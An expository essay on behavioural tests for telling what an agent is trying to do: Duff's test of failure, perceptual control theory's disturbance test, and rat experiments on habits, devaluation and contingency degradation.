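Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks that the agent lacks control in such cases, and he discusses two from Davidson. In one, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. In the other, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. The shooter can't control the pigs, and the climber has lost control of his hands.

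An agent can sometimes control an outcome just by watching and being ready to step in. Frankfurt's driver, for example, is in control of the car while coasting downhill, even if he never has to adjust its speed or direction. This complicates the free-delivery test, because an agent that does nothing may still be looking after the outcome and would object if we took over.

Agents with own-doing goals can also differ in how much of the success they want to be theirs. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, gives examples of different kinds of success in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. An unskilled darts player who hits the triple twenty succeeds only by luck, whereas an expert can take credit for aiming at it. A man who aims at his victim's heart and hits him in the head has still succeeded in killing him. But if the victim would have recovered in hospital and dies because the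 food there gives him salmonella, the attacker hasn't succeeded, even though the victim would not have been there without him. (Duff thinks judgements about who caused a death aren't purely factual, because they are partly judgements about who should answer for it.) One darts player may be delighted by a lucky throw while another wants to hit the target by skill, and we would have to offer each of them both kinds of success to find out which they want.

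It can also be unclear whether someone who has help has acted herself. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* compares two imaginary patients. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates her nerves so that her body moves as she intended. Peacocke thought the movement was not her action. In John Bishop's example, an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves, and the patient does seem to move her own arm. Bishop thinks the cases differ because the second patient's brain receives information about how the movement is going and can correct it, while in the first case that information goes to the neurophysiologist. The paper objects that even if the neurophysiologist passed the information on to the patient, it still wouldn't be clear that she was moving her own arm.

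Nobody has settled how much help an agent can accept and still count as doing something herself, and this matters for the choice test. If a woman refuses to let a neighbour clear her path but is happy for him to hold the bag while she fills it, she wants to clear the path herself with some help. An experimenter who treated any help as bringing about the outcome without her would misdescribe what she wants.

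### Duff's test of failure

Criminal courts often have to decide whether a defendant acted in order to bring about some harm or merely foresaw it. Showing that she wanted the harm and knew it would happen doesn't prove that she acted to bring it about. Duff imagines a teacher who gives a student, Pat, the low grade her essay deserves. Pat has annoyed him all term, and he is glad that the grade will hurt her. He may still be giving it only because it is fair.

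Duff proposes asking whether the action would have failed if the effect had not followed. If Pat turns out not to mind the grade and the teacher feels that his plan has gone wrong, he was trying to hurt her. If he still thinks he has done what he set out to do, her hurt would only have been a welcome side effect. Duff applies the same test to a real defendant, Mrs Hyam, who set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. Mrs Hyam foresaw that someone might be killed or injured, but her plan depended on frightening Mrs Booth and would not have failed if everyone had escaped unhurt.

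This test of failure is similar to the blocked-outcome test, but it concerns how the agent would judge the attempt rather than whether she would continue. That makes it useful for actions people perform only once, such as Mrs Hyam's lighting of the fire, where we can't observe repeated attempts to see when the agent gives up.

The test won't tell an outcome goal from an own-doing goal, because a sweeper with either goal has failed if the leaves are still there. To tell them apart, we need to know what she would think if the leaves were cleared without her. Duff imagines that Mrs Hyam's fire had gone out and lightning had then burned the house down. Mrs Hyam would not have succeeded in setting fire to it. But if the lightning had driven Mrs Booth out of town, Mrs Hyam would presumably have been content, because she wanted to frighten Mrs Booth only to make her leave.

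The test also has difficulty with intended means. Suppose a man writes to Pat asking for money and pretending to be a poor widow. She sees through the letter but sends him money anyway. He gets what he wanted without deceiving her, so the test seems to show that he never intended to deceive her, which is absurd. Duff answers that we have to apply the test using what the man believed when he sent the letter. He thought he would get nothing unless Pat believed him, so from his point of view, failing to deceive her would have meant failing to get the money.

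Duff's answer seems right, but it means that the test of failure identifies means as well as ends. Duff also supplies a different test that separates them. Someone who acts only to get a certain result would do something else if she believed it would achieve that result much more efficiently. The free-delivery test is an extreme version, in which the more efficient way is to do nothing. Duff says "much more" because people often settle for a way that is good enough. If the sweeper ignores a slightly quicker method, she may think changing isn't worth the trouble.

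Duff considers two counterexamples to his account. One man sets out to return a lost wallet for the reward, learns there is none, and returns it anyway. Another man shoots at his victim from 200 yards, although he knows he would be more likely to hit her from nearby. Duff replies that both men wanted more than we first supposed. The first wanted either to get the reward or to give the owner back his property, and each was reason enough. The second wanted to kill his victim without being caught, and a closer shot would have given him away.

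That is a natural explanation of both men's behaviour, but an observer can reconcile any behaviour with any goal by adding another want. An added want should therefore also affect what the agent does in other situations. If the gunman is worried about being caught, he should move closer when there is fog to hide him.

The test of failure is also hard to apply in practice, because we seldom know how the agent would judge the result. Animals can't tell us, and defendants have reasons to lie. Many lawyers believe that a court can only infer a person's intentions from outward behaviour, because the intentions themselves are hidden in her mind. Duff argues that if this were true, we would have no good grounds for the inference. A doctor can infer measles from a rash because people have observed the rash and the virus together many times. But if other people's intentions are always hidden, I have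 only ever observed intentions and the behaviour that goes with them in myself. Asking people what they intend would not help, since I would first have to infer that the sounds they make are speech.

One way to avoid this problem is to say that having a goal partly consists in being disposed to stop, continue and choose in a certain pattern. The tests would then reveal part of the goal itself, and not just a symptom of something behind it. Someone who thinks that goals are inner states that cause behaviour can use the same table, as long as she has some other answer to Duff. (Computer scientists have also tried to turn comparisons of this kind into definitions that they can apply to artificial agents.)

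### What can make the results misleading

The table assumes that the sweeper believes what we tell her, but she may not. Suppose the neighbour has promised to clear the path by noon and she suspects that he will forget. Even if she cares only about the path, with the numbers above she will sweep now if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the path will be clear only if she sweeps it. An observer who trusts the neighbour will think she likes sweeping. The blocked-outcome test has a similar weakness, because she may keep sweeping against the wind, hoping it will soon drop. It is better to show her a path that is already clear, or to give her enough time to learn that the wind won't stop.

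An action may also have uses that we haven't thought of. The sweeper may keep sweeping a clear path because sweeping keeps her warm or lets her talk to people walking past. She then still wants an outcome, but a different one from a clear path. We can test this by supplying that outcome too and seeing whether she stops. Each use we rule out strengthens the claim that someone wants an action for its own sake, but we can never be certain that we have thought of every use.

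People sometimes continue only because they have already started. A woman sweeping leaves off a path may make several more strokes after the last leaf has gone, before she notices or can be bothered to stop. We therefore learn more from whether she takes the broom out again the next morning, when the path is already clear. Even then, she may be sweeping out of habit, and not because she likes sweeping or wants a clear path.

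The outcome someone else brings about may also differ from the one the agent wanted. Perhaps the neighbour would blow the leaves into a heap by her gate, or expect her to look after his dog in return. If she turns down his offer and sweeps the path herself, she appears to have an own-doing goal, when she only wants the path clear without owing him a favour. We could check by having the neighbour clear the path exactly as she would and ask for nothing in return, or by letting the wind clear it. If she still prefers to do it herself, the quality of the result isn't the reason.

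People can also accept an outcome they don't care about when they don't have to give anything up for it. A woman who cares only about the sweeping may let the neighbour clear her path while her wrist heals because it would be rude to refuse, and she will seem to want both the sweeping and a clear path. We would learn more if she had to give up something small for his help, since few people would do that just to be polite.

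The free-delivery and blocked-outcome tests give the same results for all four goals in the table, but it is worth using both because different things make them misleading. Doubts about the neighbour's reliability don't explain why a woman would go on sweeping against a wind that she knows won't stop, and hopes that the wind will drop don't explain why she would sweep a path that is already clear. If she sweeps in both situations, neither explanation is enough by itself. She could still be sweeping to keep warm in both, so we would have to give her a coat to rule that out.

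## What does the agent correct when it is disturbed?

Fully supplying or preventing an outcome is often impractical, and a small disturbance is usually easier. Suppose a child kicks a few leaves back onto the garden path, and later nudges the sweeper's elbow so that her broom swings wide without missing any leaves. If she goes back for the leaves but ignores the crooked stroke, she is trying to clear the path. She is trying to sweep with a steady stroke if she ignores the leaves but steadies her arm and recovers her rhythm.

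In a *disturbance test*, we push a variable off its course and see whether the agent's actions cancel the push. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the number of leaves on a path or the angle of an elbow. The test comes from *perceptual control theory*, the work of the control engineer William Powers, who held that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to a value they have set themselves. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, trace the idea to the way the body regulates blood sugar. They see a sugary meal as a disturbance that the body corrects to keep blood sugar near a certain level, rather than as a stimulus that triggers a response. Powers applied the same idea to how people act on the world around them.

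### Pushing a statue

*The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) explains the test with the example of a life-sized statue. We first guess a variable that something may be controlling, such as the statue's tilt. We then predict how far a push would tilt the statue if only ordinary mechanics were involved, push it by various amounts in various directions, and measure the tilt. If it tilts about as far as we predicted, nothing is controlling the tilt and we need another guess.

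If the statue tilts much less than we predicted when we push it, we look for whatever is pushing back. It may only be an iron rod propping up the statue from behind, which our prediction left out. But suppose that whenever we push the statue east, its base tilts west by just enough to cancel the push, and that wires run from motors under the base to a black box a few yards away. The box may then be the controller.

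An agent can correct only what it can detect, so the last steps are to find the sensor and block it. Powers imagines an experimenter who covers a photocell near the statue. The floodlights come on and the statue still resists, so the photocell was there for something else. The experimenter then disconnects four gauges in the base that register where the weight falls, and the next push tilts the statue. (An angry groundskeeper leaps out of the bushes and arrests him, which suggests that the statue has a second controller.)

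Sometimes two guesses about what an agent is controlling are so similar that only a well-chosen disturbance can tell them apart. Suppose a computer varies the width of a rectangle on a screen and a person adjusts the height to keep its "size" constant. The rectangle starts 4 units wide and 4 high. When the computer makes it 6 units wide, the person will reduce the height to about 2.7 if they are keeping the area constant, or to 2 if they are keeping the perimeter constant. If we guessed area and the person sets the height to 2, we revise the guess and change the width again to test it.

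### The loop in numbers

A simple model shows why a controlled variable hardly moves. Let *p* be the value that the agent perceives, *o* the effect of its own action on that value, and *d* the effect of the disturbance. Let *r* be the reference, which is the value the agent is trying to maintain, and *G* the gain, which is how strongly the agent acts for each unit of error. Then:

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

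The action affects what the agent perceives while what it perceives affects the action, so we have to solve the equations together. Putting the second into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and therefore:

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the gain G is 50, the reference is 0 and a disturbance pushes the variable by 10. Then p = 10/51, so the variable moves by only about 0.2, while the agent's output moves by about −9.8. With a gain of 1 the variable would move by 5, and with no control (G = 0) it would move by the full 10, so resistance is a matter of degree.

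The free-delivery test is a special case of this loop. If the reference is 10 and nothing disturbs the variable, the agent produces about 9.8. If a neighbour contributes 10, the variable is already at the reference, so the agent's output falls to 0.

An agent with an action goal compares its own movement with the reference, so the first equation of the loop becomes p = o, and the solution is o = Gr/(1 + G). With a reference of 10 and a gain of 50, this agent produces about 9.8 whatever the wind or the neighbour does. When we disturb the outcome, it keeps its action steady and lets the outcome change, whereas an agent with an outcome goal changes its action to keep the outcome steady. An agent with an own-doing goal is harder to identify, because it will sweep up the leaves that a child kicks back, just as an agent with an outcome goal will. The two behave differently only when somebody helps.

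These equations describe where the loop settles and leave out time. In the version used in *Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993), the action keeps building up as long as any error remains, so a steady disturbance eventually leaves no error. Bourbon and Powers estimated the rate of this build-up for one person keeping a cursor level with a target. At that rate, the model would reduce a sudden error of 10 units to about 0.3 in a third of a second.

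### Finding a goal that nobody has announced

Powers devised a computer task in which an observer can work out what someone is controlling without being told. Three cursors drift left and right on a screen, each pushed by its own slow, invisible disturbance. One handle moves all three, but it moves the middle one in the opposite direction to the others. The participant picks a cursor and holds it still for about a minute. Powers reports that the handle's movement typically has a correlation of 0.995 with the disturbance to the chosen cursor, but only about 0.1 with the cursor itself. The participant can see the cursor and not the disturbance, but she corrects the cursor so well that it has little movement left to correlate with the handle's. An observer who looked for what her hand movements correlate with most would therefore miss the cursor she is controlling and pick out the disturbance.

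Good performance is much weaker evidence of what an agent is trying to bring about when nothing disturbs it. In the first stage of their experiment, Bourbon and Powers had the target move up and down in a regular pattern, and then simulated the person's performance in three ways. The simulated hand moved in proportion to the target's position in the first, replayed a pattern learned in practice in the second, and corrected the perceived gap between cursor and target in the third. The first two simulations correlated with the person's hand movements at 0.977 and the third at 0.989. All three were therefore acceptable explanations, and somebody who was only repeating a movement would have looked like somebody trying to correct the gap.

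Bourbon and Powers then varied the target's speed unpredictably. This disrupts a replayed pattern, but the simulation in which the hand followed the target still matched the person at 0.989. Finally, they added a hidden disturbance to the cursor. The first two simulations could not respond to it because they did not use the cursor's position. The person kept the cursor on target without practice, and the third simulation accurately predicted the new hand movements.

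People are bad at seeing what someone else is controlling, even when the disturbance is visible. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a 32-second video in which a demonstrator and a volunteer each held a pen inside one end of a knotted rubber band and moved it over a whiteboard. The volunteer had been told to keep the knot over a dot. As the volunteer cancelled the demonstrator's pulls, the volunteer's pen traced a shape that looked like two kangaroos boxing. None of the hundred or so viewers in the first study guessed the instruction. In the second study, 26 of the 203 people who were new to the demonstration guessed it. Most of the others thought the volunteer was drawing something, copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. Telling people to watch the knot barely helped. Of those told to do so, 5 out of 40 answered correctly, compared with 4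 out of 39 who watched the pen.

Willett and colleagues also simulated the volunteer with a program whose only task was to keep the knot in place. Its pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98 and produced much the same kangaroos. Keeping the knot in place is therefore enough to explain the drawings, though the volunteer may also have wanted to draw kangaroos.

### Three goals, one movement

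If the same movement can serve different goals, we should be able to keep the movement fixed, vary the goal and see what else changes. In Marken, Mansell and Khatib's *Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (2013), sixteen psychology students watched a shape jump around four positions on a screen, changing size as it went. At random times, the program changed the shape from a circle to a square, reversed the direction of travel or altered the order of the sizes. Pressing a mouse button undid the change. On each trial, the student had to maintain one aspect of the display: the circle, clockwise travel or the size order "small, medium, large". The display ran at four speeds, from 50 to 450 milliseconds per frame.

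The researchers excluded two students who had repeatedly scored below chance (50%), and analysed the other fourteen. At the fastest speed, students kept the shape correct for the most time, then the direction, then the order of sizes. They got better at maintaining the direction when the display slowed to 100 milliseconds per frame, and better again at 200. They didn't get significantly better at maintaining the order of sizes until the display slowed from 200 to 450.

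The students pressed the same button in every condition, so the differences must have come from what they were trying to maintain. Marken and colleagues took this as evidence against theories in which the brain controls its motor output instead of the perceived result, arguing that such theories predict equally fast corrections whenever the response is the same. That conclusion seems premature, because people have to recognise a change before they respond to it, and a change of order may take longer to recognise than a change of shape. The experiment also didn't test whether an observer can discover an unknown goal, since the students knew from the start what they had to control. But it illustrates why a record of someone's movements may not reveal her goal. To identify a student's goal, an observer would have to compare the button presses with the changes on the screen and see which kind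 of change she was correcting.

### Variation that makes no difference

Sometimes we can learn what an agent corrects without disturbing it. Nobody repeats a movement exactly, so we can look at which of the agent's own variations it corrects. In 1999, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner published a way of doing this for studying human movement, called the *uncontrolled manifold* method. The manifold is the set of all combinations of movements that give the same result. An agent that cares only about the result can let its movements vary within that set, but it should correct any variation that would take it outside.

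Suppose someone presses two separate sensors, with one finger on each. On three attempts the forces are (3, 7), (5, 5) and (7, 3). Each finger's force varies by 4 units, but the sum is always 10. The sensors don't make one finger press harder when the other presses more lightly, so the person seems to be aiming at the total.

Real totals are never perfectly constant, so we compare how much the sum of the two forces varies with how much their difference varies. If the two fingers' errors were unrelated, the sum and the difference would vary equally. Here the difference takes the values −4, 0 and 4, while the sum doesn't vary at all. Over many more attempts, a sum that varied much less than the difference would be good evidence that one finger was compensating for the other's errors.

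A person whose goal was a posture in which both fingers press equally hard would show the opposite pattern. Forces of (3, 3), (5, 5) and (7, 7) keep the difference at 0 while the sum rises from 6 to 14. If the goal were one exact posture, such as 5 units from each finger, both forces would stay near 5. Small errors in the two fingers would then be largely unrelated, and the sum would vary about as much as the difference.

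We have to check that physics isn't producing the pattern. If the two fingers were holding up a tray that weighed 10 units, their forces would add up to 10 whenever the tray was still. A constant sum would then show only that the person was keeping the tray still, which we could already see, not that she was aiming at a particular total force.

### Does a thermostat have a goal?

A thermostat passes the disturbance test. When someone opens a window on a cold day, the heating comes on and the room stays warm, and if we disconnect the sensor, control fails. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken accepts this result because he thinks purposeful behaviour is control. In his view, a thermostat is doing the same kind of thing as a tea drinker who gets the cup to her lips even though it becomes lighter with every sip.

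Many people would say that the tea drinker wants her tea and the thermostat doesn't want anything. Kelley's requirement that an action succeed by the agent's own lights gives one reason for this, since it is the householder who decides what temperature counts as success. Powers's theory does place the reference inside the system, but having a number stored inside it is not obviously enough to make the standard the thermostat's own. (Mansell and Carey acknowledge that the theory's combination of purpose and mechanism has drawn serious objections, though they think its supporters have largely answered them.)

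The objection seems right that cancelling disturbances isn't enough for wanting, unless we are willing to say that thermostats want things. But if we have other grounds for thinking an agent has goals, we can still use the test to find out which goals it has. Even with a thermostat, we can use it to find out which variable is being kept steady. If we hold an ice cube against the thermostat's sensor, the heating will run in a room that is already hot, so the variable is the sensor's temperature. The thermostat keeps the room warm only because the sensor is usually about as warm as the room.

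Some things return to their place after a push but fail this test. A marble at the bottom of a bowl fails it, like the statue with the iron rod. The marble rolls back, but anyone who takes the bowl into account will predict that, and the marble has no sensor to block.

### Appearances and means

People can go wrong in the same way as the thermostat. Powers points out that if a slowly moving prism stood between the screen and the participant's eyes, she would keep the image of the cursor steady while the cursor itself moved. In the rubber-band experiment, the simulation fitted the volunteer's movements best when its target for the knot was some way off the dot. Using that target cut the typical error from 7% to 3%. Willett and colleagues concluded that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and keeping the knot where it appeared to be over the dot.

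Control theorists express this by saying that agents control perceptions, but that doesn't mean perceptions are all that agents want. Someone who cares where the knot really is will still put it in the wrong place if it looks right from where she is standing. We could find out what she cares about by telling her about the error. If she then moves the knot until it looks wrong to her, she wanted it to actually be over the dot.

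*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes a disagreement among researchers about what a baseball fielder controls as he runs to catch a fly ball. He may be keeping the ball's path straight in his field of view, or keeping its image from speeding up or slowing down. Marken's own simulation catches the ball by keeping the image rising at a steady rate. Whichever proposal is correct, the fielder presumably controls the image only because doing so brings him to the ball.

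The fielder also shows that agents defend a means as firmly as an end. Perceptual control theory's explanation is that goals are arranged in levels, and the higher goals set the references for the lower ones. The volunteer pulled on the rubber band to keep the knot over the dot, and kept it there to follow an instruction. If we test only the knot, we can't tell whether the volunteer has a further reason for keeping it there.

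We can often separate means from ends by changing the situation so that the means no longer helps. Mansell and Carey mention that someone bothered by bright light can turn her head, move into the shade or put on sunglasses. In a gust of wind she will hold on to the sunglasses, so wearing them passes the disturbance test. But when the sun goes behind a cloud she takes them off herself, which suggests that wearing them was only a means to reduce glare.

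### Protecting a movement

The disturbance test looks for something that stays constant while the agent's actions vary. This can be an outcome, but it can also be a posture or a movement. Marken invites his readers to close their eyes, move an arm, and notice that they feel the angle of the joints and the tension in the muscles. On his view, people control these perceptions like any others. People can also control a pattern of motion. In Powers's task, a participant can decide to keep a cursor swinging slowly from side to side, and will then correct anything that upsets the swing.

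If we lean on a dancer's outstretched arm and she pushes back, she is protecting the position of her arm. A waiter carrying a tray of glasses would push back too, but to protect the glasses. We can test this by taking the tray away and seeing whether he keeps his arm up.

A test is more convincing when the agent can't protect both the movement and the outcome. The task with the three cursors already meets this condition, because the disturbance determines how the hand must move to hold a cursor still. Someone who only wanted to rock the handle at a steady pace would resist a tug on the handle and let all three cursors drift.

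An agent that seems to want only to perform an action may be pursuing an outcome, because it can control sensations that an observer can't see. A greylag goose rolling an egg back to her nest with her bill completes the movement even if an experimenter takes the egg away. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen described this in 1938 as a fixed pattern of action. Marken suggests that she is trying to restore the pressure of the egg against the back of her bill. He compares her to people doing a tracking task, who keep moving the mouse after the program has secretly disconnected it from the cursor. The goose's behaviour fits both accounts. Pressing something else against her bill when the egg is gone might help distinguish them, since on Marken's account that should change how she moves.

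Failure to resist a push is weaker evidence about what an agent wants than resistance is. Marken says the test can rule out that the agent is trying to control a particular variable, but can't show that it has no purpose. The agent may also care about the variable but not notice the push, be too weak to oppose it, or find the change too small to bother with. This matters especially for action goals, because people often don't mind exactly how they do the things they enjoy. A woman who loves sweeping may not mind when someone nudges her elbow, and may carry on with a different stroke. To find out whether she wants to sweep, we would have to grab the broom and see whether she pulls it free.

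## Is the animal acting for a result or repeating a learned movement?

An agent that keeps acting regardless of the outcome may be acting out of habit and not want anything. A man who sweeps every Saturday because the broom is by the door would keep sweeping in both the free-delivery and blocked-outcome tests, and so would a woman who loves sweeping.

A habit is even harder to spot in someone who also cares about the outcome. If the man likes to see the path clear, he will be glad of the neighbour's help when he sprains his wrist. He also sweeps paths that are already clear, so he will seem to want both a clear path and the sweeping itself, when he wants only the clear path and sweeps out of habit.

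Psychologists developed ways of detecting habits in rats partly because they disagreed about whether rats had goals. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces the dispute to Clark Hull and Edward Tolman. Hull thought that rewards strengthen links between stimuli and responses until the stimulus triggers the response automatically. Tolman thought that rats learn what leads to what, form a kind of map of their surroundings and use it to get what they want.

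### The old place or the old turn

A rat in a plus-shaped maze starts each run in the south arm, turns right at the centre and finds food in the east arm. It may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned to turn right. To find out, we start it from the north arm, so that the east arm is on its left. If it learned where the food is, it should turn left into the east arm. If it learned to turn right, it should end up in the west arm.

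In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared how fast rats learned to go to a place with how fast they learned to make a particular turn. Each rat started some runs from one arm of the maze and others from the opposite arm. One group always found food in the same place, and the other always found it by making the same turn. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group made ten correct runs in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the turn group did so within 72 runs. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats find it easier to go to a place than to make a particular turn.

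Other experimenters soon found the opposite. Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats in plain surroundings where the only landmark was a reflective disc. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats ignored it and made their usual turn. After a decade of such results, Frank Restle concluded in 1957 that rats use whatever cues are available and are not by nature either kind of learner.

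Even the rats that seemed to have learned a place may have learned a compass direction instead, because in Tolman's maze a rat that always went to the same place also always left the centre in the same direction. Blodgett and two colleagues separated place from direction in 1949 by moving the whole maze around the room, and rats that had to find a fixed place made the most errors. Whyte describes a later experiment in which most rats failed to learn the place when the maze moved sideways, but learned it quickly when the experimenters rotated the maze. The rats may not have noticed the sideways move, because the view from the two starting points was so similar.

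Rats can also change strategy with practice. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats from one starting arm for seven days, then started them from the opposite arm on the eighth. After these 28 training runs, most of the untreated rats went to the old place. After another 28 runs, most of them made the old turn when tested again on day 16. Chang and Gold saw the switch sooner. They tested six rats after every 20 runs. Five went to the old place in the first test, but turning was more common in all four later tests.

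Packard and McGaugh also injected some of the rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic, to switch off part of the brain during the test. They targeted either the hippocampus, which helps animals remember places, or the caudate-putamen, which is involved in learned responses. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* reports that on day 8 switching off the hippocampus stopped the rats from favouring the old place, while switching off the caudate-putamen made no difference. By day 16 most untreated rats were making the old turn, and switching off the hippocampus didn't change that. But rats with the caudate-putamen switched off went back to the old place, so they evidently still remembered where the food used to be.

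In a later experiment, Packard injected glutamate, which strengthens learning, into one of the two regions after early training sessions. Rats given it in the hippocampus still went to the old place on day 16, while rats given it in the caudate-putamen were already making the old turn on day 8.

Turning right doesn't show that a rat wanted to turn right, or that it had stopped acting for the food. A hungry rat might turn right because it expects food that way, and be mistaken only because we moved its starting point. A rat might also run to the old place out of habit. The maze shows which route the rat has learned. To find out why it takes that route, we have to change how much it wants the food.

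### Spoiling the food

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson published an experiment that can distinguish the two. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever removed, they made the rats ill after eating the pellets, so the rats came to dislike them. Finally, they returned the lever but gave no pellets. The rats pressed less than they would have if they had still liked the pellets, which suggests that they had been pressing to get them.

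In the devaluation test, we make an outcome less attractive and see whether the agent performs the action less often before the action produces that outcome again. When we test a rat that has learned to press for pellets, we withhold the pellets because getting ones it now finds disgusting could weaken even a habit. The rat might then press less because of what had just happened, not because it foresaw what pressing would bring.

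Some invented numbers make the reason clearer. Suppose a habit has a strength *V*, and after each press the rat adjusts it by a tenth of the difference between the reward *r* and the existing strength:

new V = V + 0.1(r − V)

Suppose training has brought V to 0.9. We then spoil the food while the lever is absent, so the food's value to the rat drops from 1 to 0. The habit stays at 0.9 because the rat has not pressed the lever since. If we let pressing produce the spoiled food, the habit would fall to 0.81 after one press and to about 0.73 after two, while a rat that still liked the food would keep pressing as strongly as before. The two rats would soon behave differently even if neither could foresee the result of pressing. If neither rat gets any food, r is 0 for both and their habits weaken at the same rate, so any difference between them must come from something other than habit.

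A rat that foresees the result can change its behaviour as soon as it stops liking the food. If it expects a press to bring food nine times out of ten, pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 while it likes the food and 0.9 × 0 = 0 once it doesn't. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) presents a computer model that combines the two kinds of learning. One part stores the value of each response, while the other predicts which places the animal will reach and multiplies those predictions by the reward now available there. The model relies more on whichever part has been predicting better, with a bias towards the stored values because they take less computation to use. Like Packard and McGaugh's rats, it first goes to the old place and later repeats the old turn.

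A rat may also fail the devaluation test because it doesn't realise that the outcome is now worth less. Most of us know that dinner will be less appealing after a large lunch, but rats seem to have to learn this about each food. In one experiment, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much as before unless they had previously eaten those pellets while less hungry. Without that experience, they could have been pressing for the food and overestimating how much they would enjoy it. So before we conclude that an animal is acting out of habit, we have to give it a chance to discover that the food is worth less.

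### Combining the two tests

Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, combined the devaluation test with the maze. They trained 24 rats to find chocolate-flavoured pellets and tested each rat twice from the opposite arm, with no food in the maze. Before one test, the rat could eat as many chocolate pellets as it liked for an hour. Before the other, it could eat its ordinary food for an hour, so it was about as full but had not tired of chocolate.

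After eating ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old place and 10 made the old turn. After eating chocolate, 6 went to the old place and 18 made the old turn. Kosaki and colleagues concluded that rats go to the old place because they want the food there, but make the old turn out of habit. When the rats no longer wanted chocolate, they had less reason to go to the old place, so more of them followed the habit.

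They also considered that the rats might have remembered where the chocolate had been and avoided that place. If so, the rats were relying on their memory of the place in both tests, and more of them should have gone there when they still wanted chocolate. The 14-to-10 split makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a rat could switch strategies between tests.

Their second experiment supports the idea that the turn is a habit. Twelve rats with damage to the hippocampus mostly made the old turn whether or not they had just eaten chocolate. This experiment took place in a room with clearer landmarks, and undamaged rats mostly went to the old place in both tests, but they took longer when they were full of chocolate. An observer who recorded only where the undamaged rats went would have missed the effect of devaluation.

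But the old turn sometimes depends on what the animal wants. Goodman describes a study by De Leonibus and colleagues in which mice kept running their usual route from the usual arm after the researchers made the food unpleasant. When the mice started from the opposite arm, however, this devaluation made them less likely to make the old turn. The unfamiliar start may have interrupted the habit, since habits depend on the situation that normally triggers them.

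### Making the lever pointless

Another test, *contingency degradation*, makes the action unnecessary for getting the outcome. The animal still wants the food or water, and still gets it if it presses the lever, but it would get just as much if it did nothing.

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, did this with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. He divided time into seconds and set one probability of water for each second in which the rat pressed and another for each second in which it did not. The difference between the two measures how much pressing helps:

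ΔP = P(water | press) − P(water | no press)

Suppose the probability of water is 0.05 in a second with a press and 0 in a second without one. A rat that presses every second gets about three drinks a minute, and a rat that never presses gets none. If we raise the probability without a press to 0.05, the difference between the two probabilities, ΔP, falls to 0 and both rats get about three drinks a minute. Hammond found that rats pressed less when he reduced this difference, even though water kept arriving.

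The rats seem to have pressed the lever because pressing it brought them water. But they could have pressed less because they were less thirsty or because they were busy drinking. To check, we could train a rat to press a lever for water and pull a chain for food, then give it free food. If it pulls the chain less but keeps pressing the lever, neither a general loss of appetite nor the time it spends eating explains the change.

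In the free-delivery test, the neighbour clears the whole path before the sweeper picks up her broom, whereas in contingency degradation the rat gets free water a little at a time and has to learn that pressing no longer helps. A rat that presses constantly can't learn this, because it never sees what happens when it stops. It may keep pressing only because it doesn't yet know how the lever now works.

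### What "goal-directed" leaves out

Dickinson and Balleine combined these ideas in 1994 into two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal must act because it knows the action causes the outcome, and because it currently wants that outcome. Contingency degradation tests the first criterion, and devaluation the second. An animal that meets both criteria fits Davidson's account of action, in which a belief and a desire explain what the agent does.

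The criteria work well for separating an outcome goal from a habit, but they can misclassify an action goal. A rat that presses a lever because it enjoys pressing will continue when we spoil the food and when we give it food for free. By these criteria it isn't acting towards a goal, so researchers who recognise only two categories will say it has a habit. A rat with a double goal may press somewhat less in both tests but still not stop. A rat that wants to get the food by its own efforts will stop in both, as it would if it wanted only the food.

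"Goal-directed" in this research therefore means directed at a result beyond the action. An animal whose behaviour is not goal-directed in this sense may still want to perform the action.

### Does practice turn actions into habits?

Rats often become less sensitive to devaluation with longer training, and many textbooks treat this as the normal course of learning. But Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported an exception in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In the hunger experiments described above, longer training also seemed to make rats ignore their experience of eating pellets while less hungry, but that experience affected their pressing again when the researchers gave them more of it.

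How rats earn food matters, as does how long they train. If every press has the same chance of producing food, a rat that presses twice as often gets about twice as much. If food becomes available at unpredictable times and stays available until the next press, pressing more often gets the rat very little extra. Rats trained the second way tend to be less sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because how much food they get depends so little on how much they press.

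Rats do form habits in some conditions. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), researchers trained rats to press different levers for food pellets in response to different signals, then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. Those rats went on to eat far fewer pellets, but their lever pressing did not reliably drop when the researchers tested them without food.

It is less clear whether practice has the same effect on people. In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had people press buttons for snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people who had trained for three days did not. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) later reported five experiments, including two attempts to replicate the 2009 result, in which longer training did not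 make people's actions more habitual.

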